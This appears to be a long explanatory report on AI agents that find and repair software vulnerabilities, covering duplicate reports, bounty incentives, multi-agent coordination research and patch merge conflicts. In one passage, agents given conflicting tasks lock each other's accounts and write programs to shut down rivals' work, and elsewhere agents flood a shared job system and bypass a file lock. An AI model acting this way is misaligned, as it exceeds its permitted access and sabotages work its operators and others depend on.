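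By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. That 56% fix rate is well above the 12% of Anthropic's reports that had a patch in early November, but the comparison favours the pilot because its six projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, all belonged to a GitHub funding programme for security, while Anthropic had written to 680 projects of every kind. A fair test would require sending checked and unchecked reports to similar projects.

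The pilot's reports still had to be checked, but Microsoft paid for that work. If all seven researchers worked full time on each project, they spent up to 84 working days on the 99 reports. The volunteers received each finding with a proposed repair. Because Microsoft pays for the checking, it also has a reason to limit what it sends, unlike a hunter who runs a $315 scan.

Companies cannot catch every duplicate by filtering their own findings. Microsoft and GitHub can merge repeats in their findings and drop flaws that are already public, but another company may have privately reported one of the remaining flaws the day before. Only someone who sees both reports, such as a clearinghouse, can match them.

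### What duplicates are good for

A second report of a flaw is evidence that the flaw is real if the two finders would not have made the same mistake. The false alarms at Samba varied, which suggests that agreement between unrelated finders is some evidence of a real flaw. Agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence, since Claude repeated one false alarm throughout Snyk's test.

Duplicate reports can also help a maintainer decide what to fix first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* argues that the value of a report depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw before the developers repair it. If three hunters report the same flaw in a week, an attacker could probably find it too, so it is more urgent than a flaw that nobody else would have found, which can wait.

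The number of reports alone is a poor guide to how easy flaws are to find, because it also depends on how many people were looking and for how long. The same study found that hunters rediscovered 8.6% of flaws in Chromium's stable releases, which the public uses, and 4.3% in its development releases. But the stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters (1,297 compared with 198), and their flaws stayed open more than six times as long (an average of 81 days compared with 12). A rediscovery rate only twice as high therefore suggests that flaws in the stable releases are harder to find.

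A maintainer can benefit from knowing that there were five long reports without reading them all. If a program or a clearinghouse merged the reports and kept the count, the maintainer would get most of the benefit for a fraction of the effort.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap between finders can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later take a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists estimating faults in large programs among the method's other uses.

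For two agents that find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Suppose one agent finds *n*₁ = 40 flaws, another finds *n*₂ = 30, and *m* = 12 flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the agents have found 58, so about 42 remain. For small samples, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 97 here and still works when the agents find no flaws in common.

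Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they applied it to 13 reviews of planned features but could not check the answer, because nobody knew the true number of defects. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a security version, in which one team finds flaws and leaves them in place to see whether a second team finds them too. This works only while the code stays the same, since fast-changing code gains new flaws during the count. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites earlier attempts to use capture-recapture on security audits by language models.

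The formula is difficult to apply to AI agents mainly because it assumes that each agent's findings are independent. Agents that share a model, a prompt or search habits will have more findings in common than chance would produce. Since *m*, the number of shared findings, is in the denominator, a larger overlap makes the estimate smaller. If the same two agents find 40 and 30 of the 100 actual flaws but share 24 findings instead of 12, the estimate falls to 50. Together they have found 46 different flaws, so a maintainer would conclude that four remain when there are 54.

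Differences in difficulty have the same effect even if the agents work independently. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws that each of two agents finds 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. Each agent would find about 26 flaws, and about 17 of those, mostly easy ones, would be found by both. The formula then gives a total of 40 instead of 100, which leaves out most of the hard flaws.

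Other errors push the estimate up. False alarms lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If one list were complete and correct and half the entries on the other were false, the estimate would be twice the true number. The same happens to a lesser degree when someone fails to notice that two reports describe the same flaw, or when agents specialise in different types of flaw and so overlap less than chance would predict. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out the effect of shared models. A low estimate from two similar agents is therefore weak evidence that a program is nearly free of flaws. Agents built on different models, with people checking their findings, would give a better estimate.

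### How rewards shape where people search

Paying only the first reporter encourages hunters to be quick, and it also affects which flaws they look for.

In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) modelled *k* selfish searchers who each pick one site without knowing where the others will go. The sites differ in value, and the group does well if its members visit many valuable ones between them. They compared rules for rewarding searchers who pick the same site. If every visitor receives the full value, all of them go to the best site, and the group may find only about 1/*k* of what it could have. If visitors split the value, the group finds at least half as much as the best uncoordinated group. The best rule gives a lone visitor the full value and gives nothing to visitors who share a site.

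Paying a bounty to the first reporter is nearly the same as splitting the reward. When two equally fast hunters pursue the same flaw, each has a half chance of the whole reward, which on average equals half the reward. Suppose they can choose between a flaw worth $1,000 and one worth $400, and each will find whichever they look for. Even if a hunter expects a rival to pursue the larger flaw, pursuing it too earns $500 on average, which is more than $400. Both therefore pursue the larger flaw, and nobody finds the smaller one. If hunters who chose the same flaw received nothing, each would choose the larger one about 71% of the time. Together they would find flaws worth $1,114 on average, compared with $1,000 under the first-reporter rule and $1,400 if they could agree on who pursued which flaw.

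No bounty programme could safely adopt the best rule, because a hunter could cancel a rival's payment by submitting a copy of the finding, and people who expected others to report the same finding might stop reporting. The model also assumes that everyone knows the values in advance, chooses once and always finds what they look for. Still, it is a reason to be careful about proposals to pay for duplicates. Paying every reporter in full would reward people for searching where everyone else does, although a small payment for a useful confirmation would do less harm.

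A programme can instead change its rewards. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* recommends stronger incentives to search development releases, where far fewer hunters work and developers can repair a flaw before most users receive it. The same approach could draw people towards neglected parts of the software, if the maintainers know which parts those are. Changing the rewards will not redirect people who search for reasons other than money. The curl project has paid nothing since February but still received ten reports a day in October.

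## Why do agents with a common goal fail to coordinate?

Bounties give hunters a reason to crowd onto the same flaw and hide where they are looking, but agents that share a goal completely and gain nothing from secrecy also repeat and spoil one another's work. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have studied the causes since the 1990s. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. In the multi-agent version, several programs learn this way in the same environment, so each one's reward depends partly on what the others do.

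### One reward and several partial views

The standard model of a team of agents with a common goal is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, by Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, applies to network defence. At each step, every agent sees only part of the system and chooses an action based on what it has seen so far. How the system then changes depends on all the actions together, and all the agents receive the same reward. They aim to maximise the total reward over time.

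Suppose a company has one agent watching its laptops and another watching its servers. The laptop agent notices a stolen password, and the server agent notices an odd login. If they could pool everything they saw, a single program could decide for both. Since they can't, each has to predict what the other will do.

For two agents making a single choice, the expected reward from one agent's action *a* is

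*Q*(*a*) = Σ π(*b*) *r*(*a*, *b*)

Here *b* is the partner's action, π(*b*) is the probability that the partner chooses it, *r*(*a*, *b*) is the reward they both receive, and the sum runs over all the partner's possible actions. An agent that learns by trial doesn't know π or *r*, so it estimates *Q*(*a*) by averaging the rewards it has received after choosing *a*.

Those averages go out of date because the partner is learning too, which changes π. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For example, the server agent might learn to ignore odd logins because the laptop agent always resets stolen passwords. The laptop agent might learn to skip the resets because the server agent used to block odd logins. Neither then stops the intruder, because each has adapted to the other's old behaviour.

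A shared reward also makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its own action helped, which is called the credit assignment problem. If five agents act and an attack stops, all five receive the reward, including one that only restarted a printer. That agent may need many more trials to learn that restarting the printer did not help stop the attack.

### The climbing game

Even two agents that repeatedly face the same simple choice, with no hidden information about the system, can settle on a poor outcome. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the table.

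| | A chooses a₀ | A chooses a₁ | A chooses a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chooses b₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B chooses b₁ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B chooses b₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest reward is 11, which the agents get when A chooses a₀ and B chooses b₀. But at first the agents know nothing and choose at random. A's average reward is then (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 for a₀, −7.7 for a₁ and 3.7 for a₂. B's averages are −6.3 for b₀, −5.7 for b₁ and 1.7 for b₂. So A comes to prefer a₂ and B comes to prefer b₂, and this pair of actions earns 5.

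From there, B finds that b₁ yields 6 instead of 5 while A keeps choosing a₂. Once B has moved to b₁, A finds that a₁ yields 7 instead of 6. They are then stuck, because if either one alone switches to its action in the best pair, both lose 30. If B chose only between b₀ and b₁, it would have to choose b₀ about 77% of the time before a₀ became A's best action, and B has no reason to do that while A stays at a₁.

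This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent rates each action by how well it does on average across the partner's choices, so it prefers an action that is tolerable whatever the partner does to one that is excellent only when the partner makes the matching choice. Two agents that manage the encryption keys at either end of a connection could fail in the same way. If both switch to new keys, the connection is safer, but if only one switches, the connection fails. While they experiment separately, most attempts to switch will cause an outage, so both may learn to keep the old keys.

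An agent that could see the whole table would still be caught in this trap if it expected its partner to choose b₁. One remedy is for each agent to rate an action by the best reward it has brought, instead of the average. Both would then choose the first action, since 11 is the largest number in the table. This works only when the same pair of actions always brings the same reward. If rewards vary by chance, an agent can keep choosing a bad action because it once went well. If the agents can send messages and will act on them, a simpler remedy is for one to propose that both switch on the next turn.

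### Exploring without repeating one another

Agents that are still learning also have to divide up what to try. If they pool their results and use the same rule to choose the next experiment, they will all choose the same experiment. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that agents exploring together should respond to one another's results, keep to a plan long enough to finish it, and differ in what they try.

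Methods designed for a single learner tend to fail on one of these points. If every agent follows the most optimistic interpretation of the shared results, they all follow the same plan. If each agent makes a fresh random guess at every step, their actions differ, but they keep switching plans before they complete anything.

In Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's seed sampling method, each agent draws a random number, or seed, at the start and keeps it. The agent combines its seed with the shared results to form a plausible guess about the environment, and does whatever would be best if that guess were right. New results change every agent's guess, but the different seeds keep the guesses different while the evidence is inconclusive.

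Suppose ten agents are looking for the one route out of ten that leads to an important server, and each route takes five steps to check. If they all follow the same rule, they all check the same route, so they cover one every five steps. If each instead picks a route at random and follows it to the end, they check between six and seven different routes on average in the first five steps. They then share what they found and choose among the unchecked routes.

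Seed sampling works better than the uncoordinated search in the previous section because agents share their results. In that search, nobody knew which boxes the others had opened. Teams inside one company could use seed sampling, but rival bounty hunters are unlikely to tell each other where they have already looked.

### Five defenders on one simulated network

Researchers usually test learned teamwork in network defence on CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition. TTCP (2024), a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, ran it from February to May 2024. In the scenario, an imaginary country must protect the base station that coordinates its drone patrols from a neighbour's cyber-attack. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the organisers wanted to know whether teams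 of learned defenders could protect large networks that a single one struggles with.

Rigoni and colleagues describe five defenders. Four guard one part of the network each, and the fifth guards the three zones of the headquarters. Most can choose from more than 80 actions, such as analysing a machine or restoring it from a clean copy, and the fifth has more than 200. Together they have over eight billion possible combinations of actions at every step, which is why designers split the decision among several agents. Each defender can also send the others an eight-bit message. The team starts with zero points and loses some whenever the attacker disrupts a service or the simulated office workers can't do their jobs.

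*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP, which scored −193.68 on the competition's leaderboard, uses a graph network, a model that treats machines as linked points and can apply what it learned about one machine to others. This is useful because the simulator changes the number of machines from game to game. In H-MARL Expert, whose developers report a score of −129.53, one level of the system chooses the kind of task and another carries it out.

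These scores are a weaker measure of teamwork than they seem. Only 4.65 points separated the first two places on the leaderboard, but when Rice and colleagues reran the same KEEP program with different random choices, the uncertainty in its average score spanned more than 20 points. The simulator also subtracts one point for each order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the competition's published reward tables. In a direct comparison of the two defenders, H-MARL led by 50.9 points, of which 40.3 came from ordering fewer restorations and only about ten from keeping the network running better.

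The audit also found a coordination failure between allies. Some actions take several steps, and the simulator silently discards any new order sent to a defender that is still busy. The information each agent gets from the competition doesn't show which defenders are busy. Rice and colleagues had built an automatic supervisor that sent orders to the defenders, and many of its orders were lost. When the supervisor waited for each defender to be free, the team's score improved by 25.3 points with KEEP and 27.6 with H-MARL. Against a more aggressive attacker, the gains were 172.7 and 316.3 points.

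### What messages added

Rigoni and colleagues tested whether the eight-bit messages help. In one version each defender announced its next action, in another it used two bits to signal suspicious activity, and in a third it sent counts of infected processes and events. None of these worked better than no communication in the long run. The two-bit signal made results worse, and the richer messages helped only early in training. One explanation the researchers offer is that the agents had quickly settled into habits that no single agent could improve on, so extra information made no difference. If so, the defenders had the same problem as the agents in the climbing game, on a larger scale.

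They also tried to solve the credit problem by rewarding each defender for the state of its own part of the network. The defenders did worse than with a shared reward, probably because those with little to do rarely received any feedback.

Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, let the agents learn what to tell each other. They used smaller networks in the same simulator. Each network had three parts, with one defender in each, and a scripted attacker tried to reach an important server. In their method, DIAL, a message is an ordinary number during training, and feedback from the receiver teaches the sender which messages are useful. After training, an agent can send only a single bit, and a zero means it sends nothing.

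The table compares DIAL with QMIX, a common method that uses information about the whole network. The defenders' sensors detected half of the attacker's activity. Scores closer to zero are better, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Simulated network | DIAL, one-bit messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| Small, with ordinary users who cause false alarms | −18.4 ± 1.8 | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
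| Large | −26.4 ± 1.5 | −43.4 ± 4.6 |

On the large network, DIAL lost 39% fewer points than QMIX, and allowing longer messages made no difference. But Contractor and colleagues did not test DIAL with its messages switched off, so some of the gain may come from other differences between the methods. They had also given defenders a way to act on the messages. In a simpler game, DIAL was slightly behind QMIX (−8.2 against −7.3) until the researchers added a rule that a defender could investigate its machines after receiving a message, even if it had seen no threat itself. With that rule, DIAL moved slightly ahead (−6.4 against −7.1), which suggests that a single bit can be enough if both sides know how to respond to it.

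Nobody has shown that learned messages would also help on the larger CAGE network, where Rigoni and colleagues' hand-designed ones did not.

### From simulations to real networks

In a simulator, a defender restores a machine by choosing that action from a fixed list, and the action always has the effect the programmers gave it. On a real network, a defender writes commands for particular devices, and a command that blocks an intruder may also cut off the payroll system. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) point out in *COHORT* that simulators cannot reveal such side effects. Many collisions between defenders are side effects of this kind, so a team could score well in CAGE and still disrupt other agents' work on a real network.

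The simulated attackers are also predictable. Rice and colleagues' more aggressive attacker had the same actions as the standard one but pursued damage more directly, and both defenders lost about six times as many points against it. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks on a live network. The research's explanation of why teams fail should still apply to real agents, because they also see only part of a system and have to guess what others will do. The scores and the size of any gain from messages probably won't carry over.

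Frydman and colleagues' own experiment was closer to real conditions. They built copies of company networks that ran the actual software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers, and had language-model agents write commands for these devices. One agent suggested a defence, another wrote the commands and a third criticised them. The researchers then replayed the attack. In 46.7% of attempts, the defence hindered the attacker and left the network connected, compared with 10.7% when a single agent using the same model did everything. About three quarters of the improvement came from dividing the roles and the rest from the repeated criticism.

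These agents worked in a fixed order on one defence at a time, so they had little chance to interfere with each other. The test for side effects checked only that machines could reach each other and the internet. Still, the result shows that a team can do much better than one agent when a designer assigns the tasks in advance.

### Language models as teammates

Language-model agents might be expected to coordinate without a designer, because they can explain their plans in plain English and know a great deal about how human teams work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same open-source program. They worked on separate copies, saw only their own assignments, and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged both sets of changes and ran the tests for both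 features. They knew the assignments were compatible because they had already written a joint solution for every group of features.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that did both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which reduced the number of clashing edits but hardly changed the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but still failed because they had never discussed the values their code should use.

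Early, specific messages worked best. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the edits clashed in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided clashes also mentioned line numbers more often. These are correlations, so the better planners may have had other advantages, but early plans went with fewer clashes at almost every level of difficulty.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 26%, the agents had not communicated properly, for example because one ignored a direct question. In 32%, an agent had not done what it promised. In the remaining 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives an example in which one agent warned that adding a certain section to both copies would create a conflict, and its partner replied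 that it would add the complete section anyway. In terms of the earlier formula, the first agent had told its partner *b*, but the partner kept using its old guess about π(*b*).

Agents with a common goal fail to coordinate partly because neither can see the other's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this problem worse, because developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check. They suggest that agents exchange evidence, such as the exact code where their changes will meet.

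### Teams that search for flaws

Searching for vulnerabilities should be easier to share, since one agent's missed flaw doesn't break another's work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code. It made this comparison with two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

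The Opus 4.8 team found 41 vulnerabilities. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 while generating 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces), and the independent agents found 21 while generating 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its findings were in parts of the projects that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per finding. Working together therefore did not clearly make the search more efficient, although some of the team's agents built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. The team also missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found.

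Other tests in the study show how similar agents get in each other's way. When 30 copies of one model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Many of them tried to get ahead by submitting requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This might have worked for one agent, but it failed badly when many did it. These agents lacked the variety that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's seeds provide. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

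### Do more capable models coordinate better?

Newer models have improved at some kinds of teamwork, but not in step with their other abilities. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online game together. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

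Performance jumped more suddenly in a test of shared information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one and facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of every other model did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so most models could do the reasoning but failed to bring out or use what one member knew. A defence team could fail the same way if only one agent had seen the decisive sign of a break-in.

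Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force more quickly. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the others. Their instructions were incompatible, so this was conflict rather than miscoordination, but the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs to shut down each other's work. Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of their 120 runs with a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end. However, Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace.

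Tests by other researchers also had mixed results. *CoCoBench* (2026), which covers planning by embodied agents such as robots, found that average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, though the strongest models held fairly steady. *TeamBench* (2026) compared single agents with teams that had separate roles. Teams helped models that did poorly alone, raising Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, gained only 2.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. A good solo agent has less to gain from a team, so the overhead of coordinating can cancel out the benefit.

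How a team is organised may matter as much as which model it uses. *Relic* (2026) compares three setups on 47 of the CooperBench tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26 tasks and an ordinary pair completed 13, so working in a pair halved the newer model's success, as it had for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. Two agents using Relic, a system for organising teams of agents, completed 28. They clearly did better than the ordinary pair, but 28 is too close to 26 to prove that they did better than a single agent.

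The two agents in that test belonged to the same operator, who could put both into one system. When separate companies send agents to patch the same library, nobody has the authority to organise them, and the agents may have no way to exchange messages.

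## What goes wrong when several agents repair the same code?

A maintainer who receives several repairs for one library has to combine them into one working version. Two repairs can each be correct and still fail together, and merge tools detect only some of these failures. The measurements published so far cover the failures these tools detect.

### Three kinds of patch conflict

Suppose an online bookshop calculates each bill with the line "total = price × quantity". A customer can order minus two books, and the shop would then owe the customer money. Agents A and B each take a copy of the program to fix this bug.

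A *textual* conflict arises if both agents edit that line, with A treating any negative quantity as zero and B stopping the order with an error message. Developers usually combine changes with Git, a version-control system that records every version of a project's files. Git compares each agent's copy with the version they both started from and accepts changes to any passage that only one agent edited. If both changed the same passage in different ways, Git stops and marks the passage for somebody to resolve. It also stops if one agent edited a file that the other deleted, or if both created a file with the same name and different contents.

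In a *semantic* conflict, edits merge cleanly but break the program when combined. Suppose agent A makes the checkout function reject any quantity below one. Agent B fixes the returns page, which lets staff enter any refund amount. B has the page call the checkout function with a quantity of minus one, so that the refund always matches the price. Each repair works on its own, and Git merges them without a warning because they are in different files, but the checkout function now rejects every refund.

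In a *lost update*, a later write erases an earlier repair. Suppose A's repair is already in the shared version, but B has corrected a spelling mistake in an older copy of the checkout file. If B submits only the correction, Git keeps both changes. If B fetches the latest version and pastes its whole old file over it, the faulty line comes back, and Git records an ordinary edit by B. The same thing can happen when an agent resolves a textual conflict by keeping its own side. In both cases, the repair stays in the project's history, but nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

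Git misses the second and third kinds because it compares text and has no record of what a change was for. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) also describes build conflicts, which fall between textual and semantic conflicts. For example, one agent changes a function to require an extra input, and another adds a call to the function in its old form. In many programming languages, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, will reject the combination. The compiler also misses semantic conflicts and lost updates, so catching one automatically requires a test of the behaviour that broke. The bookshop would need a test that tries to refund a book.

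### How often AI-written changes conflict

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI coding agents into their target projects. Git reported textual conflicts in 27.67% of the requests, ranging from about 15% for GitHub's Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI's Codex. Smaller changes conflicted less often. The rate was 9.9% among the smallest requests, which typically changed two lines. It rose to nearly 30% at 25 lines and levelled off at about a third. A repair that adds one missing check is therefore less likely to conflict than one that rewrites a function.

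The overall rate probably overstates how often agents' changes conflict in general. Ogenrwot and Businge left out pull requests that maintainers had already merged, because Git does not preserve the conflicts that people resolve before a merge. That left about 15% of the original collection, and a request that stays open for months is more likely to conflict because the rest of the project has changed since it was opened. The simulation also counted conflicts with anyone's work, including human developers'. The study has no human comparison group, though it cites earlier research on 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. It also cites a finding that merge conflicts explain only a little over 1% of rejected agent requests.

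Xu and his co-authors directly studied conflicts between coding agents. In their data from December 2024 to July 2025, 79.4% of agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same project. They took one such pair from each of 747 projects and could test 716 of them. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs when the same product wrote both requests and 41.7% when different products did.

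The second figure is the closer match for rival companies patching a shared library, but it comes from only 115 pairs and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The two groups also came from different projects, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of project that attracts several products. About 42% of the conflicts that Git reported involved a whole file, which either one agent had deleted and the other had edited, or both had created.

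Even at the lower rate of 19.8%, conflicts add up quickly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. Ten open changes make 45 pairs, so maintainers would face about nine conflicts. None of these figures is specific to security repairs. Two agents repairing the same flaw will often edit the same few lines, so their patches should conflict more often than unrelated changes.

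Textual conflicts are also the easiest to handle, since Git stops and shows where they are. The agents in CooperBench hardly did better when fewer of their edits clashed, so most of the harm there probably came from incompatibilities that Git does not report.

### Overwritten repairs in a compiler project

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, saw agents overwrite one another's repairs in early 2026. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the C programming language in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. No agent was in charge, and each chose its own next task.

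To avoid duplicating work, each agent claimed, or "locked", a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. Locking worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one.

The agents began to interfere with each other when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The main loss was probably duplicated work, but overwriting would also have erased a repair that only one agent had made.

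Carlini divided the work using GCC, an established C compiler he could trust. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel ran, Claude's compiler had handled those files correctly. If it failed, the program switched some of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work on separate repairs again.

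Checking files separately still missed some faults. Certain pairs of kernel files worked when Claude's compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both, and finding those pairs took a further search. Semantic conflicts between patches follow the same pattern. The agents also began to break existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which automatically tests each change before accepting it. This helped, but he reports that new features and bug fixes still frequently broke things as the compiler neared the limits of the model's abilities.

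His way of dividing the work depended on a second compiler that already worked correctly. Maintainers repairing a flaw in their own library seldom have a correct version to compare it with.

### What locks cost, and what replaced them

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, also started with locks and gave them up. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank that used a shared file to claim tasks and see what the others were doing. Each agent was supposed to hold a lock while updating the file. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others crashed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents also changed the file without taking the lock, so the lock did not reliably protect the file.

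Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the shared record at any time, but the system rejected an agent's write if the record had changed since that agent last read it. Applied to the bookshop's files, this rule would prevent the lost update, because A repaired the checkout file after B read it. It would not prevent the failed refunds, because those arose when A and B changed different files.

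The new method was simpler and more robust, but the agents became cautious, making small, safe changes and leaving the hard problems to one another. Lin reports that giving agents separate roles solved most of this problem. Planner agents study the code and create tasks, worker agents each finish one task without consulting other workers, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also created an integrator agent to resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

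With this arrangement, hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, all adding to the same version "with minimal conflicts". Lin doesn't say how many conflicts there were, and Cursor sells coding agents, so it benefits from a favorable report. The result is still plausible, because a planner that hands out separate tasks prevents many conflicts before the workers write any code.

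### Why faulty patches make conflicts worse

Combining repairs is harder when some of them are wrong. If a patch stops a crash without removing its cause, a second agent may be unable to reproduce the flaw and drop a better repair. A patch that wrongly changes existing behaviour may also break another patch that relied on that behaviour.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the FLAWED study of how often this happens with hard cases. Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, chose six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair each flaw 540 times per model, varying the instructions and the tools available. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up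 the official fix.

A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. The researchers had expected more than 67% to succeed.

| Outcome of the 6,080 remaining patches | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else wrongly | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

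The success rate was 31% when the instructions described the flaw and its repair correctly, and 15% when they were wrong about the cause or the kind of fix needed. A mistaken diagnosis in a shared report could therefore halve the success rate of every agent that relies on it.

Some of the successes were also fragile. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw did so by blocking access to a dangerous component but left it in the program. If two agents each blocked a different route to it, their patches might merge cleanly and pass both agents' tests while a third route stayed open. Clean fixes made up 26% of all attempts, and taking away a third of them leaves about 17%. Keith Hoodlet, one of the study's authors, also gave a figure of 17% in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. He described it as a share of the clean fixes, but a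 share of all attempts fits the published numbers better.

If a maintainer has two patches for the same flaw, and each independently has a 26% chance of being clean, at least one will be clean about 45% of the time, but both only about 7% of the time. The second patch is therefore an advantage if the maintainer can tell which one to keep. If the maintainer applies both, a good repair may end up beside one that adds a new flaw. Patches are no more independent than findings are, so the actual advantage is probably smaller.

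FLAWED was deliberately hard, so its rates should not be taken as typical of AI repairs. Each official fix involved several files, functions or paths through the code, and some of the instructions were wrong on purpose. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet said the team wanted flaws less than two months old so that the models would not have memorized the answers. Results varied widely across the six flaws. The models ran at their default effort settings, and after publication 1Password acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited the models' performance.

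Another weakness is that the two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it, in a fresh session, and one from the other model. The published rates average the two grades, and people reviewed cases in which the models disagreed.

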